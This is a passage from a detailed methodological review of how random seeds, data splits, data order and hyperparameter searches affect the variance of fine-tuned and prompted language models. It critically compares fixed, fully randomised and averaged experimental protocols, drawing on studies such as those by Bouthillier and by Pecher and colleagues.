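Both methods answered the same questions, so the program pairs their results by drawing one set of columns and using it for both tables. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers both averages. If the methods also share seeds, the program uses one set of rows for both tables. Otherwise, it draws the rows separately for each method.

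In the earlier example, method B beat method A by one point on each of three shuffles. Drawing the same rows for both methods therefore gives a difference of exactly one point in every bootstrap round, while drawing them separately gives differences with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The first result does not justify reporting an interval of zero width, because a bootstrap resamples only the seeds that were run. With few seeds, it understates the standard error, on average by roughly 18% with three seeds and 11% with five.

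Pairing may help most with the pretraining seed, because two fine-tuning methods that start from the same pretrained copy share its strengths and weaknesses. If pretraining accounted for 73.6% of the variance, as it did among the 43 random models above, and all of that variance affected both methods equally, comparing them on the same pretrained copies would give as much precision as nearly four times as many independent runs. The gain is probably smaller, because some pretrained copies will suit one method better than the other.

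### The fixed configuration is also a random draw

The main objection to the fixed protocol is that it doesn't remove the randomness in the other factors. As Pecher and colleagues put it, the randomness is still present in the choice of the fixed configuration. For example, a researcher who draws one data split and uses it for every run has sampled only one of the possible splits.

The Spanish news task shows how this can mislead. Training on one Spanish example per class raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 84.0%, but the standard deviation between buckets was 2.35 points. If the scores are roughly normal, about one bucket in five would make the model worse than no Spanish training at all. Suppose a researcher drew one of those buckets and trained on it with 40 seeds. Given the spread between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found, the standard error of the researcher's average would be less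 than a tenth of a point. The researcher would be very sure that Spanish examples lower accuracy, and running more seeds would only increase that confidence.

The same problem affects studies that try to identify which factor matters. Pecher and colleagues found that earlier studies had attributed effects to the wrong factor because they ignored interactions between factors. For example, researchers had reported that models which learn from examples in a prompt are consistently sensitive to the order of those examples. That sensitivity was no longer consistent once the experiments accounted for interactions.

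The variance measured across seeds also depends on the hyperparameters, which are held fixed. Zanolini and Le's four recipes used the same ten seeds and the same data order, but their standard deviations were 11.1, 34.8, 44.9 and 111.9. Before the runs, they had written down a prediction that the interaction would be clearly positive. The estimate was 70.7, but its interval, from −13.5 to 154.8, included zero. The standard error was 3.6 times what the original recipe's spread would have implied, because results varied much more under the changed recipes.

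One good reply from defenders of the fixed protocol is that some configurations are not sampled from a larger population. If everyone fine-tunes the same released model and reports results on the same official test set, they may only need a conclusion about that model and test set. This argument is weaker for the data order or the initial weights, because the next person to use the method will usually draw new ones.

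The other reply is to fix a set of configurations instead of a single one, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 40 buckets. They tested every method on the same buckets, so the comparison was controlled, and 40 were enough to show how much the result depends on the choice of bucket. This answers the objection for the buckets, but not for the single seed that all the runs shared.

### Is a fixed-order spread a lower bound?

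*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* offers a more modest defence by claiming that a fixed-order spread is at least a lower bound. The grid of nine runs showed that this claim can fail for a particular configuration, but not whether it fails in practice.

Zanolini and Le report the most direct test. Twenty runs that differed only in their initial weights had a standard deviation of 14.0, and twenty runs with varied data order had one of 18.5. The ratio of 1.32 is in the direction that the lower-bound claim predicts, but its 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 2.10, so the spread may instead stay the same or shrink. Confirming a ratio of 1.32 would take about 50 runs of each kind. The comparison is also imperfect because the second set of runs came from a later session, and each run was so short that a new order meant training on different documents.

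*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* uses three seeds, which is far too few for such a test. It predicts that randomising the data order would widen its intervals modestly and leave its main conclusions intact, since those depend on averages and rankings. But even if the true standard deviation rose by 32%, three new runs would show a smaller spread than the three old ones more than a third of the time. A different data order could also change the averages and rankings, and running more seeds with the old order would not reveal this. Giving each run its own data order, and using the same orders for both methods, would have addressed this without extra training.

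## The case for varying everything at once

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend drawing a new data split, new initial weights and a new data order for every run, and varying as many other factors as the budget allows. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes factors whose particular values interest the researcher, such as the two methods under comparison, from factors whose values merely stand in for a larger set, such as shuffles or training sets. The recommendation to vary everything applies only to the second group.

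### A benchmark score as one random draw

Bouthillier and colleagues treat a benchmark score as a random variable. The procedure that produces it splits the data into training, validation and test sets, searches for good hyperparameters, trains a model with the best ones found, and scores that model on the test set. Chance enters at every step, including the search. A published score is one draw from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both taken over all splits and all random choices.

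Their ideal estimator of μ repeats the whole procedure k times, with a new hyperparameter search each time, and averages the scores. The repetitions are independent, so the variance of the average is σ²/k. The estimator also takes a great deal of compute. If each search tries 200 settings, 100 repetitions require about 20,000 training runs.

The lower-compute estimator searches for hyperparameters once, then repeats only the final training and scoring with the winning ones, which takes about 300 runs in the same example. Its versions differ in what else varies between runs. The drawback of reusing one search is that hyperparameters that suit its split and seeds may not suit others.

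### Why more runs stop helping

Runs that share a fixed setting tend to score high or low together. If v is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between two runs with the same fixed settings, then

variance of the average = v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρv

The first term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the second approaches ρv, the same variance that 1/ρ independent runs would give. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of correlated runs can give a lower variance than two independent runs.

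This correlation can't be seen within one study. Imagine 50 research groups that each draw their own data split and then train ten times with different initial weights. A group with an easy split gets ten high scores and a group with a hard split gets ten low ones, so in the pooled results two runs from the same group resemble each other more than two runs from different groups. Inside one group, every run has the same split and the scores just scatter around that group's average. (The paper writes v as a variance for given fixed settings, which obscures this. For given settings the runs are independent and their average does converge, but to the average for those settings instead of μ.)

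Let F be the variance that redrawing the fixed settings would cause, and R the variance from everything else, including interactions. Then ρ = F/(F + R), and the variance of the average becomes F + R/k, so averaging more runs reduces R's contribution but not F's.

Suppose F and R are each 2 squared percentage points. With ten runs at one fixed setting, the variance of the average is 2.2 and its true standard error is 1.48 points, but the researcher, who sees only R, would report 0.45. Randomising the fixed settings for each run as well reduces the variance to 4/10 and the standard error to 0.63. Bouthillier and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that adding sources of variation makes an estimate more precise. The estimate improves here because averaging now reduces F as well as R, while the variance of a single run on a randomly drawn split is 4 either way.

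The setting that fine-tuning runs most often share is the pretrained model. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 125 fine-tuned models from the MultiBERTs project, five from each of 25 pretrained copies. Runs from the same copy had a correlation of 0.38 on SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind as MNLI, the correlation was 0.13, barely distinguishable from zero. The next table shows how many independent runs a study with one pretrained copy would be equivalent to. Its last row uses the 73.6% of variance that pretraining accounted for among the 43 random models described earlier.

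| Correlation | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (RTE) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.38 (SST-2, MNLI) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 (the example above) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.736 (43 random models) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

These limits matter only for conclusions about pretrained models in general. A comparison based on one checkpoint estimates what Knopov and Shvai call "a different and narrower quantity".

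The same arithmetic applies whenever runs share something. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents that write to their own memory, five models each ran on the same nine seeds. Runs with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, so the 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones. Treating all 45 as independent would have given a standard error of 0.056 instead of 0.105. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit for evaluation noise by testing 16 models repeatedly on the same 99 programming problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would divide the variance by only 1.34 and narrow the confidence interval by 14%.

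### What the experiments found

Bouthillier and colleagues tested their argument on five tasks. For two of them, they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, which has about 68,000 examples, and on RTE, which has about 2,500. For the other three, they trained an image classifier, an image-segmentation model and a small network that predicts how strongly peptides bind to an immune protein. All the BERT runs started from the same pretrained copy, so only the new output layer had random initial weights.

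One group of researchers first measured each source of variation separately, by changing its seed 200 times while keeping the other seeds fixed at their initial values. To resample the data, they drew a training set with replacement and tested the model on examples left out of the draw. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data, and about as much as changing the data order.

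The paper best known for recommending full randomisation measured each source of variance while holding the others fixed, so its ratios come from a single configuration of those other sources.

They then compared the estimators, with up to 100 runs in each average. They repeated each version of the low-compute estimator 20 times with new fixed settings, so each repetition is like one of the 50 research groups above. The spread of the 20 averages shows the method's true error, including the part that a single study can't measure.

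| What varies between runs, after one hyperparameter search | What the average is worth at best, in ideal runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Varying only the initial weights was common practice at the time, but it was as good as two ideal runs only on RTE, its best task. The figure of 100 in the last row is an exception. It comes from the peptide network, the only task on which the lower-compute estimator matched the ideal one, perhaps because the hyperparameter search adds little variance there. The gain for BERT was smaller. All these equivalents are rough, because a standard deviation from 20 repetitions has an error of about 16%, which makes the equivalent number of runs uncertain by about a third.

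The ideal estimator took 1,070 hours for 100 runs because it searched for hyperparameters 100 times. Each version that searched only once took 21 hours, about 51 times less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) credits this saving to randomisation, describing the result as randomising many sources at about 51 times less compute than controlling each one. But varying only the initial weights also takes 21 hours. Randomising more sources gives a better estimate for the same 21 hours because it lowers the correlation between the runs. The bias from the single search stayed about the same however many other sources varied.

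Randomising more can be very easy. One added line of code, which calls the library's seeding function immediately before training starts, would stop the runs in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* from sharing a data shuffle.

### Deciding whether one method beats another

Better averages still leave the question of how large a lead should count. Bouthillier and colleagues propose looking at how often method A beats method B. The researcher trains both methods on k random splits, ideally with the same draws for both, and calculates the share of pairs in which A scores higher. Resampling the pairs with replacement gives a 95% confidence interval for that share, and the decision depends on where the interval lies:

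- If its lower end is at or below 0.5, noise could explain the result and the researcher draws no conclusion.
- If its upper end is at or below 0.75, any advantage is too small to matter.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, A is better.

The threshold of 0.75 is a convention. They chose it because it separated random fluctuations from published improvements reasonably well in their five tasks, and they leave the final value to the research community. For independent, normally distributed scores with equal spread, it corresponds to a lead of 0.95 standard deviations, so the lead that counts as "large enough to matter" depends on how noisy the task is. With the standard deviations that Knopov and Shvai report for the MultiBERTs, A would need a lead of 5.8 points on RTE but only 0.2 on MNLI. The meaning changes again if the methods share draws, because even a tiny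 lead gives a probability of 1 if it appears on every split.

The rule is also more lenient than it sounds, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75. Method A can pass by winning 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%. If the two methods were equally good, A would win at least 20 pairs about 3% of the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared three decision rules in simulations based on the means and variances from their tasks. A false positive here means declaring A better when it isn't, and a false negative means failing to declare A better when it wins at least 75% of the time.

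| Decision rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, A ahead by about 2σ | About 10% | About 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, A ahead by about 2σ | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than running each method once because Bouthillier and colleagues use a threshold of 2σ, which they set to match the average improvement in published results. A method that wins 75% of the time leads by only 0.95σ, so its average lead over 50 runs reliably falls below the threshold, while its lead in a single run sometimes exceeds it by luck. They acknowledge that the threshold is the main problem, and that a t-test would set it from the variance and the number of runs. The table is therefore good evidence against using a fixed threshold for all comparisons, but it doesn't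 show that their test is better than an ordinary t-test.

They recommend at least 29 runs of each method, which should limit false negatives to 5% when A's true probability of winning is 0.75. That seems too few runs for the test as they describe it. The recommendation comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, but their estimate counts only the 29 matched pairs. If A's true probability of winning were 0.75, it would get the necessary 20 wins about 83% of the time. Reaching 95% would take roughly 45 pairs.

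### Objections and replies

Full randomisation doesn't show where the spread comes from, and can make every factor look equally important. Someone choosing between two methods doesn't need to know the source, because if B is better on average over splits, shuffles and initial weights, it is the better choice whichever of them caused most of the spread. Finding the source in order to reduce the spread takes a separate experiment, like the one Bouthillier and colleagues ran.

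A more practical worry is that a few noisy runs will miss small but real gains, as independent full randomisation often did with ten runs in the earlier example. The number of runs needed rises quickly as effects get smaller. By the Mann–Whitney formula, detecting the advantage of a method that wins 55% of the time takes more than 700 runs. On RTE, where the MultiBERTs have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, detecting a one-point difference with 80% power would take about 580 runs of each method. By Knopov and Shvai's calculation, showing that two methods are equivalent to within one point takes 636 runs on RTE, compared with five on SST-2.

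It is also hard to know in advance how many runs a study needs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on fine-tuning speech models, estimates that detecting the same difference in one fairness measure takes three seeds for gender, five for ethnicity and 94 for accent. These estimates are based on six runs, so they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Pilot studies with fewer runs can be badly wrong. With three runs per method, *AQLoRA* (2026) found that one method's variance was 71 times the other's, a statistically significant ratio, but the ratio fell to 1.9 when a fourth run was added to each.

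The reply is that a single configuration appears powerful because it leaves out part of the uncertainty, which also causes many false alarms. Sharing draws between the methods can recover some of the lost power if their scores rise and fall together. Another approach uses information the runs have already produced. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, adjusted the final scores of image models for their validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 8.8%, about the same as adding ten runs. With ten runs per model, it widened the interval in all nine, so it doesn't help researchers who have only a few runs and need it most.

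Using a single hyperparameter search is harder to defend. Bouthillier and colleagues concede that the loss of quality is unavoidable without the budget for repeated searches. A longer search would probably not make the outcome more consistent, because in most of their cases the spread between independent searches had settled before the fiftieth trial.

Recent work on LoRA shows how much poorly chosen hyperparameters can distort a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the same 15 seeds for both and learning rates set in advance. For one model, ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. At selected learning rates, every LoRA run came within a point of full fine-tuning's median. Running more seeds at the original rates would only have made the misleading gap look more certain.

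Published improvements to LoRA have the same weakness. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that at one very low learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.8%. But when the methods were tested over a wide range of rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retuned ten LoRA methods and also concludes that badly chosen learning rates give "a false sense" of progress.

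Repeating the hyperparameter search averages out the luck of individual searches, but the comparison stays unfair if they all cover a range that suits only one method. Bouthillier and colleagues made sure their ranges included the best values from the original studies. A researcher with a limited budget is probably better off running one adequate search for each method than several careless ones.

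Williams notes that training sets resampled from one dataset overlap, so they are not independent samples of the world, which is a problem even for the ideal estimator. He points to a version of the t-test that allows for the correlation. Bouthillier and colleagues define μ as an average over splits of the dataset at hand, and the error of σ²/k therefore shrinks to zero only for that target. If the 2,500 examples in RTE are unusual in some way, every training set resampled from them will be unusual in the same way, and no number of splits will reveal it.

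### Evidence from newer language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of estimators on a large language model, with a new hyperparameter search for every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* still recommends randomising and matching the sources of variation, but cautions that the 2021 results do not show how much agents vary on long tasks.

Knopov and Shvai's data allow a partial check of the claim that data matters more than seeds. The variance expected from the finite test set was 3.6 times the variance between runs on SST-2 and 2.9 times on MNLI, which agrees with the claim. On RTE, however, the variance between runs was more than four times what the test set would explain. Unlike the runs of Bouthillier and colleagues, these started from different pretrained copies, but pretraining explained little of the variance on RTE, so the difference probably has another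 cause. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek runs also suggest more variance between runs than the test set would explain. Neither comparison includes the effect of resampling the training data, which the 2021 figures do. The ranking of the sources evidently depends on the task, which is a reason to randomise all of them rather than guess which one is safe to fix.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found an effect of training set size with a single seed, but the effect disappeared with three new seeds. In the single-seed runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and one of the steps was statistically significant given the 1,000 test items. With the new seeds, the average error was between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at all four sizes. The new runs varied the initial weights, data order and dropout but kept the same nested training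 sets, so a different choice of examples could still change the result.

A few studies also redraw the data. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) compared two ways of selecting training examples, first with three training seeds and then with independently rebuilt subsets. One method won all 12 paired runs on the rebuilt subsets. If the pairs are independent, one of two equally good methods would win all 12 about once in 2,000 studies. The interval that Bouthillier and colleagues propose would run from 1 to 1, because resampling 12 wins can only produce wins. They advise against using it for probabilities above 0.95.

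## Repeating the fixed protocol and averaging

Like the fixed protocol, the repeated fixed protocol isolates one factor, but it doesn't depend on a single configuration of the other factors. Pecher and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and compared it with the other two protocols.

Some of their experiments use prompting, which involves no training. In the others, they fine-tuned all the weights of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design. The largest differences between protocols come from the prompting experiments, and not all of them also appear with fine-tuning.

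### The algorithm

Suppose a researcher is studying the effect of data order. The researcher draws ten orders and 100 joint configurations of everything else: the split, the choice of labelled examples, the initial weights and the remaining randomness in the model, such as dropout. The results fill a table with 100 rows, one for each configuration, and ten columns, one for each order.

1. Fix the first joint configuration and train the model once with each of the ten orders. This is the inner loop, and it fills one row.
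2. Calculate the average and the standard deviation of the row's ten scores.
3. Move to the next joint configuration and repeat. This is the outer loop, which ends with 100 averages and 100 standard deviations.
4. Average the 100 standard deviations to get the contributed standard deviation, the effect credited to data order.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 100 averages. This is the mitigated standard deviation, the effect credited to all the other factors together.
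6. Train another 1,000 times, drawing every factor afresh for each run. The spread of these scores is the overall standard deviation. (Pecher and colleagues call this set of runs the "golden model", although it is 1,000 models.)

The three figures combine into an importance score:

importance = (contributed − mitigated) / overall

A factor counts as important if its score is above zero, which means it changes the results more than all the other factors combined.

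For Flan-T5, a small model prompted with examples from SST-2, the order of the examples had a contributed standard deviation of 0.869 points. The mitigated standard deviation was 1.928 and the overall one was 2.244. The score is (0.869 − 1.928)/2.244, or −0.47, so example order was not important. The choice of examples for the prompt scored 0.57.

### Three protocols with the same number of runs

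To make the comparison fair, Pecher and colleagues gave each protocol the same number of runs per factor, 1,000 for BERT and 200 as the standard for prompted models. The scores are macro F1, which measures how well a model identifies each class and averages over the classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are some of the standard deviations they found:

| Model, task and factor | Overall | Fully randomised | Fixed | Averaged |
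|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, prompted, SST-2: example order | 2.24 | 2.13 | 3.01 | 0.87 |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted, SST-2: choice of examples | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, CoLA: initial weights | 1.47 | 1.52 | 2.48 | 1.06 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, MRPC: data order | 2.93 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 2.08 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, SNIPS: data order | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

(CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and SNIPS which of seven things a user wants.)

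The fixed protocol overstated the effect of example order in Flan-T5 more than threefold, relative to the average. In Zephyr-7B, it understated the effect of the choice of examples, at 39% of the overall spread compared with an average of 71%.

Fine-tuned BERT shows the same problem in a milder form. Across six datasets and four factors, the standard deviation from the fixed protocol was between 0.7 and 2.4 times the averaged one, and was higher in 17 of the 24 cases. In ten cases it exceeded the overall standard deviation, including three of the six for initial weights. So the claim that a spread measured with everything else fixed is a lower bound on the full spread fails quite often in real fine-tuning. On SST-2 it failed for all four factors, which could happen if the four experiments shared one unusually sensitive configuration.

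As expected, full randomisation gave roughly the overall spread for every factor. For Flan-T5, the four figures ranged from 2.13 to 2.52 on SST-2, but from 0.98 to 6.15 on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics. A standard deviation estimated from 200 normally distributed scores should be off by only about 5%, so a few very poor runs probably had a large effect on the standard deviation in some of these experiments. Flan-T5 is prone to such runs. When Pecher and colleagues put more than two examples per class in its prompt, it began to predict the same class for every test item.

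None of this proves that the averaged figures are right. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to compare them with, so they test the method indirectly by comparing it with the other protocols, varying the number of runs, and checking that it behaves sensibly across models and datasets. Anyone who calls a fixed-protocol figure an overestimate because it exceeds the average assumes that the average is the right target. The average suits a researcher who wants to know how much a factor matters in general, but not one whose data split and labels are already settled.

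### Two definitions of "important"

The comparison also counts how often the protocols disagree about whether a factor is important, but the criterion for importance differs between protocols. Under the fixed and fully randomised protocols, a factor is important if its standard deviation is at least half the overall standard deviation. Under the averaged protocol, a factor is important if its importance score is above zero.

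The second rule is stricter. If the squares of the contributed and mitigated standard deviations add up to the square of the overall one, the score reaches zero when the contributed standard deviation is 1/√2, or 71%, of the overall one. A factor at 60% is then important under the first rule but not the second, even if both protocols measure the same spread.

This matters a great deal for BERT. On CoLA, AG News and TREC (which sorts questions into six types), the fixed protocol found all 12 combinations of factor and dataset important, while the averaged protocol rejected five:

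| BERT, dataset and factor | Fixed, share of overall spread | Averaged, share of overall spread | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, data order | 90% | 74% | −0.04 |
| AG News, initial weights | 85% | 56% | −0.17 |
| AG News, data order | 58% | 55% | −0.11 |
| TREC, initial weights | 66% | 56% | −0.33 |
| TREC, data order | 83% | 61% | −0.21 |

All five averaged figures are above half. Applying the 50% rule to both protocols would change all five verdicts and remove every disagreement on these datasets. For data order on AG News, the two protocols gave almost the same spread (0.714 and 0.686 points) but opposite verdicts.

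With a common threshold of 71%, they would disagree on two of the five: initial weights on AG News and data order on TREC. (The actual importance score can't be calculated for the fixed protocol, because a single row has no mitigated standard deviation.)

The comparison table's averaged BERT figures for SNIPS (0.308, 0.294, 0.121 and 0.103) need correcting, because the full results list them for another dataset, DB-Pedia. With the SNIPS figures from the full results, the 50% rule would reverse the two "unimportant" verdicts for SNIPS as well, though data order passes only narrowly, by 0.246 to 0.243.

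The evidence for the main conclusion about prompting, that prompted models are not consistently sensitive to example order, does not depend on the choice of rule. The averaged protocol found order unimportant in eight of the 12 comparisons for Flan-T5 and Zephyr-7B, and in all eight the effect of order is below half of the overall spread. For fine-tuned BERT, the comparison shows that the fixed protocol can badly misestimate the size of an effect, but the yes-or-no results are not good evidence of this.

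### What the averaged protocol found in fine-tuned models

The importance scores for BERT on all seven datasets were as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Choice of labelled examples | Data split | Initial weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| CoLA | 2 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| MRPC | 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.16 | 0.63 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
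| TREC | 6 | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| SNIPS | 7 | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| DB-Pedia | 14 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

The data split and the choice of labelled examples were important on every dataset for both BERT and RoBERTa. Data order and initial weights mattered mostly on the two-class tasks. RoBERTa's score for data order also fell, from 0.46 on SST-2 to −0.19 on DB-Pedia, but its score for initial weights stayed slightly above zero on every dataset except DB-Pedia.

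Small differences between scores mean little. A standard deviation calculated from 100 row averages is uncertain by about 7%, which alone moves a CoLA score by about 0.05. The CoLA scores in the table are therefore not a good reason to call initial weights important (0.04) and data order unimportant (−0.04).

Scores near the top of the range are also easy to misread. Pecher and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as meaning that a factor contributes all the deviation. But each row average comes from only ten runs, so some of the spread within rows adds to the spread between them. If a factor caused the entire spread, but the ten configurations affected each row differently, the row averages would still vary by 1/√10, or 32%, of the contributed standard deviation. The score would then be about 0.68. BERT's 0.63 for the data split is therefore close to the maximum, and does not mean that the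 split accounts for 63% of the deviation.

Pecher and colleagues conclude that data order and initial weights matter less as the number of classes grows. There are at least two other explanations. One is the length of training, which was five passes through the data on the two-class tasks and ten on the others. The longer training may have reduced the effect of order and initial weights, whatever the number of classes. Their survey lists too little training among the proposed causes of unstable fine-tuning, although later work disputes this.

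The other explanation is evaluation noise. Pecher and colleagues report scoring each run on 1,000 test examples, which change with the data split and with the choice of labelled examples. When either of these is the factor under study, noise from the finite test set is counted as part of its effect. When the factor is data order or initial weights, all runs in the same row use the same test examples, so the noise goes into the mitigated standard deviation and lowers the score.

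On some datasets, this noise could account for nearly all of the spread. BERT scored 98.8 on DB-Pedia, with an overall standard deviation of 0.36 points. If that score is the percentage of correct answers, the choice of 1,000 test examples alone would give a standard deviation of 0.34 points. For SNIPS, the standard deviation would be 0.46 from the choice of test examples alone, and was 0.49 overall. If the models trained on each of these two tasks were almost equally good, data order and initial weights would get low scores because there was little real variation to explain.

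On SST-2, however, redrawing 1,000 test examples should move BERT's 87% score by about a point, but the row averages in the data-order experiment had a standard deviation of only 0.42. Pecher and colleagues probably scored those runs on more than 1,000 examples. They evidently did so for Flan-T5, whose main SST-2 results are identical to those of a test that used the whole test set. If test set size differed between datasets, comparing importance scores across them is even less safe.

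### Averaging standard deviations hides the worst rows

Averaging standard deviations instead of variances can make a large difference when training fails under a few configurations.

RoBERTa's results on CoLA show how large the difference can be between averaging the rows' standard deviations and averaging their variances. In the data-order experiment, the 1,000 scores had a standard deviation of 4.35 points, and the row averages had one of 1.77. The variance within rows must therefore average about 4.35² − 1.77², or 15.8, which gives a standard deviation of 4.0. The published contributed standard deviation, which averages the rows' standard deviations, is only 2.42. Using 4.0 instead would raise the importance score from 0.20 to about 0.7.

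Such a gap means that much of the variance was concentrated in some rows. The most likely cause is that a minority of runs failed outright, a well-known problem when fine-tuning models of this family. The separate set of 1,000 fully randomised runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.22, supports this explanation. Without extreme outliers, the standard deviations of two samples of 1,000 scores from the same distribution would not normally differ by a third.

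The average of the standard deviations describes a typical configuration better and is less affected by a few failed runs. But it cannot be used in a decomposition of the total variance, and it understates the failures that should worry anyone who will train only once. Publishing each row's standard deviation would let readers see both the typical spread and the failures.

### Interactions stay in the average

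Pecher and colleagues describe the outer loop as a way to remove the effects of the other factors. It removes only the dependence on a single configuration, and the interactions stay in the average, as seen in the variance decomposition.

In *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) write the total-order index as the average variance within a configuration divided by the total variance. The repeated fixed protocol estimates the numerator, except that it uses standard deviations instead of variances.

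One sign that the interactions remain is that all four factors scored above zero for BERT on SST-2, meaning that each outweighed all the others combined. If the effects added up, at most one factor could do this. All four can only because the same interactions count towards several factors. The squares of the four contributed standard deviations add up to more than three times the overall variance.

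A factor that is unimportant by Pecher and colleagues' rule can still be involved in much of the variance. In the made-up grid of nine runs, whose components are known, data order has a contributed standard deviation of 2.67 and a mitigated one of 4. The overall standard deviation is 4.69, which gives a score of −0.28. Data order is therefore unimportant by the rule, even though it is involved in 45% of the variance. For the five rejected combinations of factor and dataset on CoLA, AG News and TREC, squaring the averaged shares gives rough total-order indices between 31% and 54%.

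Puy and colleagues note that analysts use a total-order index near zero to identify inputs that have a negligible effect and can safely stay fixed. An index of 31% is far from zero, so a researcher would be wrong to take "unimportant" to mean that one data order is enough for the whole study.

Every repetition starts from the same released copy of BERT or RoBERTa. Pecher and colleagues also chose the hyperparameters in advance, on one data split with one set of labelled examples, and they warn that this may have led to a poor choice. Their averages therefore cover many shuffles, splits and initial weights, but only one pretrained model and one hyperparameter search for each task.

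### The cost, and how far it can come down

For one fine-tuned model on one dataset, measuring four factors at 10 × 100 runs each takes 4,000 runs, and measuring the overall standard deviation takes another 1,000. With two models and seven datasets, the full study takes 70,000 runs. That was feasible because BERT and RoBERTa are small and had only 1,000 labelled examples. If each run took an hour on one GPU, one model on one dataset would take 5,000 GPU-hours.

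Pecher and colleagues warn that calculating the overall standard deviation from the runs already in the table, instead of from the extra 1,000 runs, may give incorrect results. In the RoBERTa example, it would have changed the overall figure from 3.22 to 4.35.

To see how few runs would do, they repeated the analysis of Flan-T5 on SST-2 with fewer rows and fewer test examples. The importance scores changed as follows:

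| Rows | Test examples | Example order | Choice of examples for the prompt | Choice of labelled pool | Data split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | −0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 100 | All | −0.47 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 10 | All | −0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −0.49 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,000 | −0.78 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 500 | −0.62 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

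Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 500 changed little. Pecher and colleagues call the findings sufficiently reliable with ten rows and 1,000 test examples, which takes about 1% of the original computation. That is fair for the verdicts, which all stayed the same, but not for the sizes of the scores, since the score for the labelled pool fell from 0.56 to 0.16. With 500 test examples, that score fell just below zero and the verdict changed.

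Using fewer test examples harmed the results more than using fewer rows because it added evaluation noise. Flan-T5 scored about 78, so testing on 1,000 examples adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. When this is combined with the original standard deviation of 2.24, the predicted overall standard deviation is 2.6, and the measured value was 2.5. The noise raised the contributed standard deviation for the data split, because changing the split changes the test examples, and it raised the mitigated standard deviation for the other factors. A smaller test set would produce this pattern even if the split had no effect on the model, though Pecher and colleagues take it as evidence that the data split affects the results most.

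This experiment used one prompted model on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about how many rows fine-tuning needs. A factor whose effect comes mainly from rare failed runs would need many more than ten rows.

Pecher and colleagues also suggest adding rows until the results change by less than a chosen threshold. This is better than picking a number without explanation, which they found in many of the papers they surveyed. But a running average changes less as rows are added. After 50 rows, one more moves it by only a fifty-first of the distance between the new value and the old average, so a small change does not show that the estimate is accurate. A confidence interval computed by resampling whole rows with replacement would be a better guide to when to stop.

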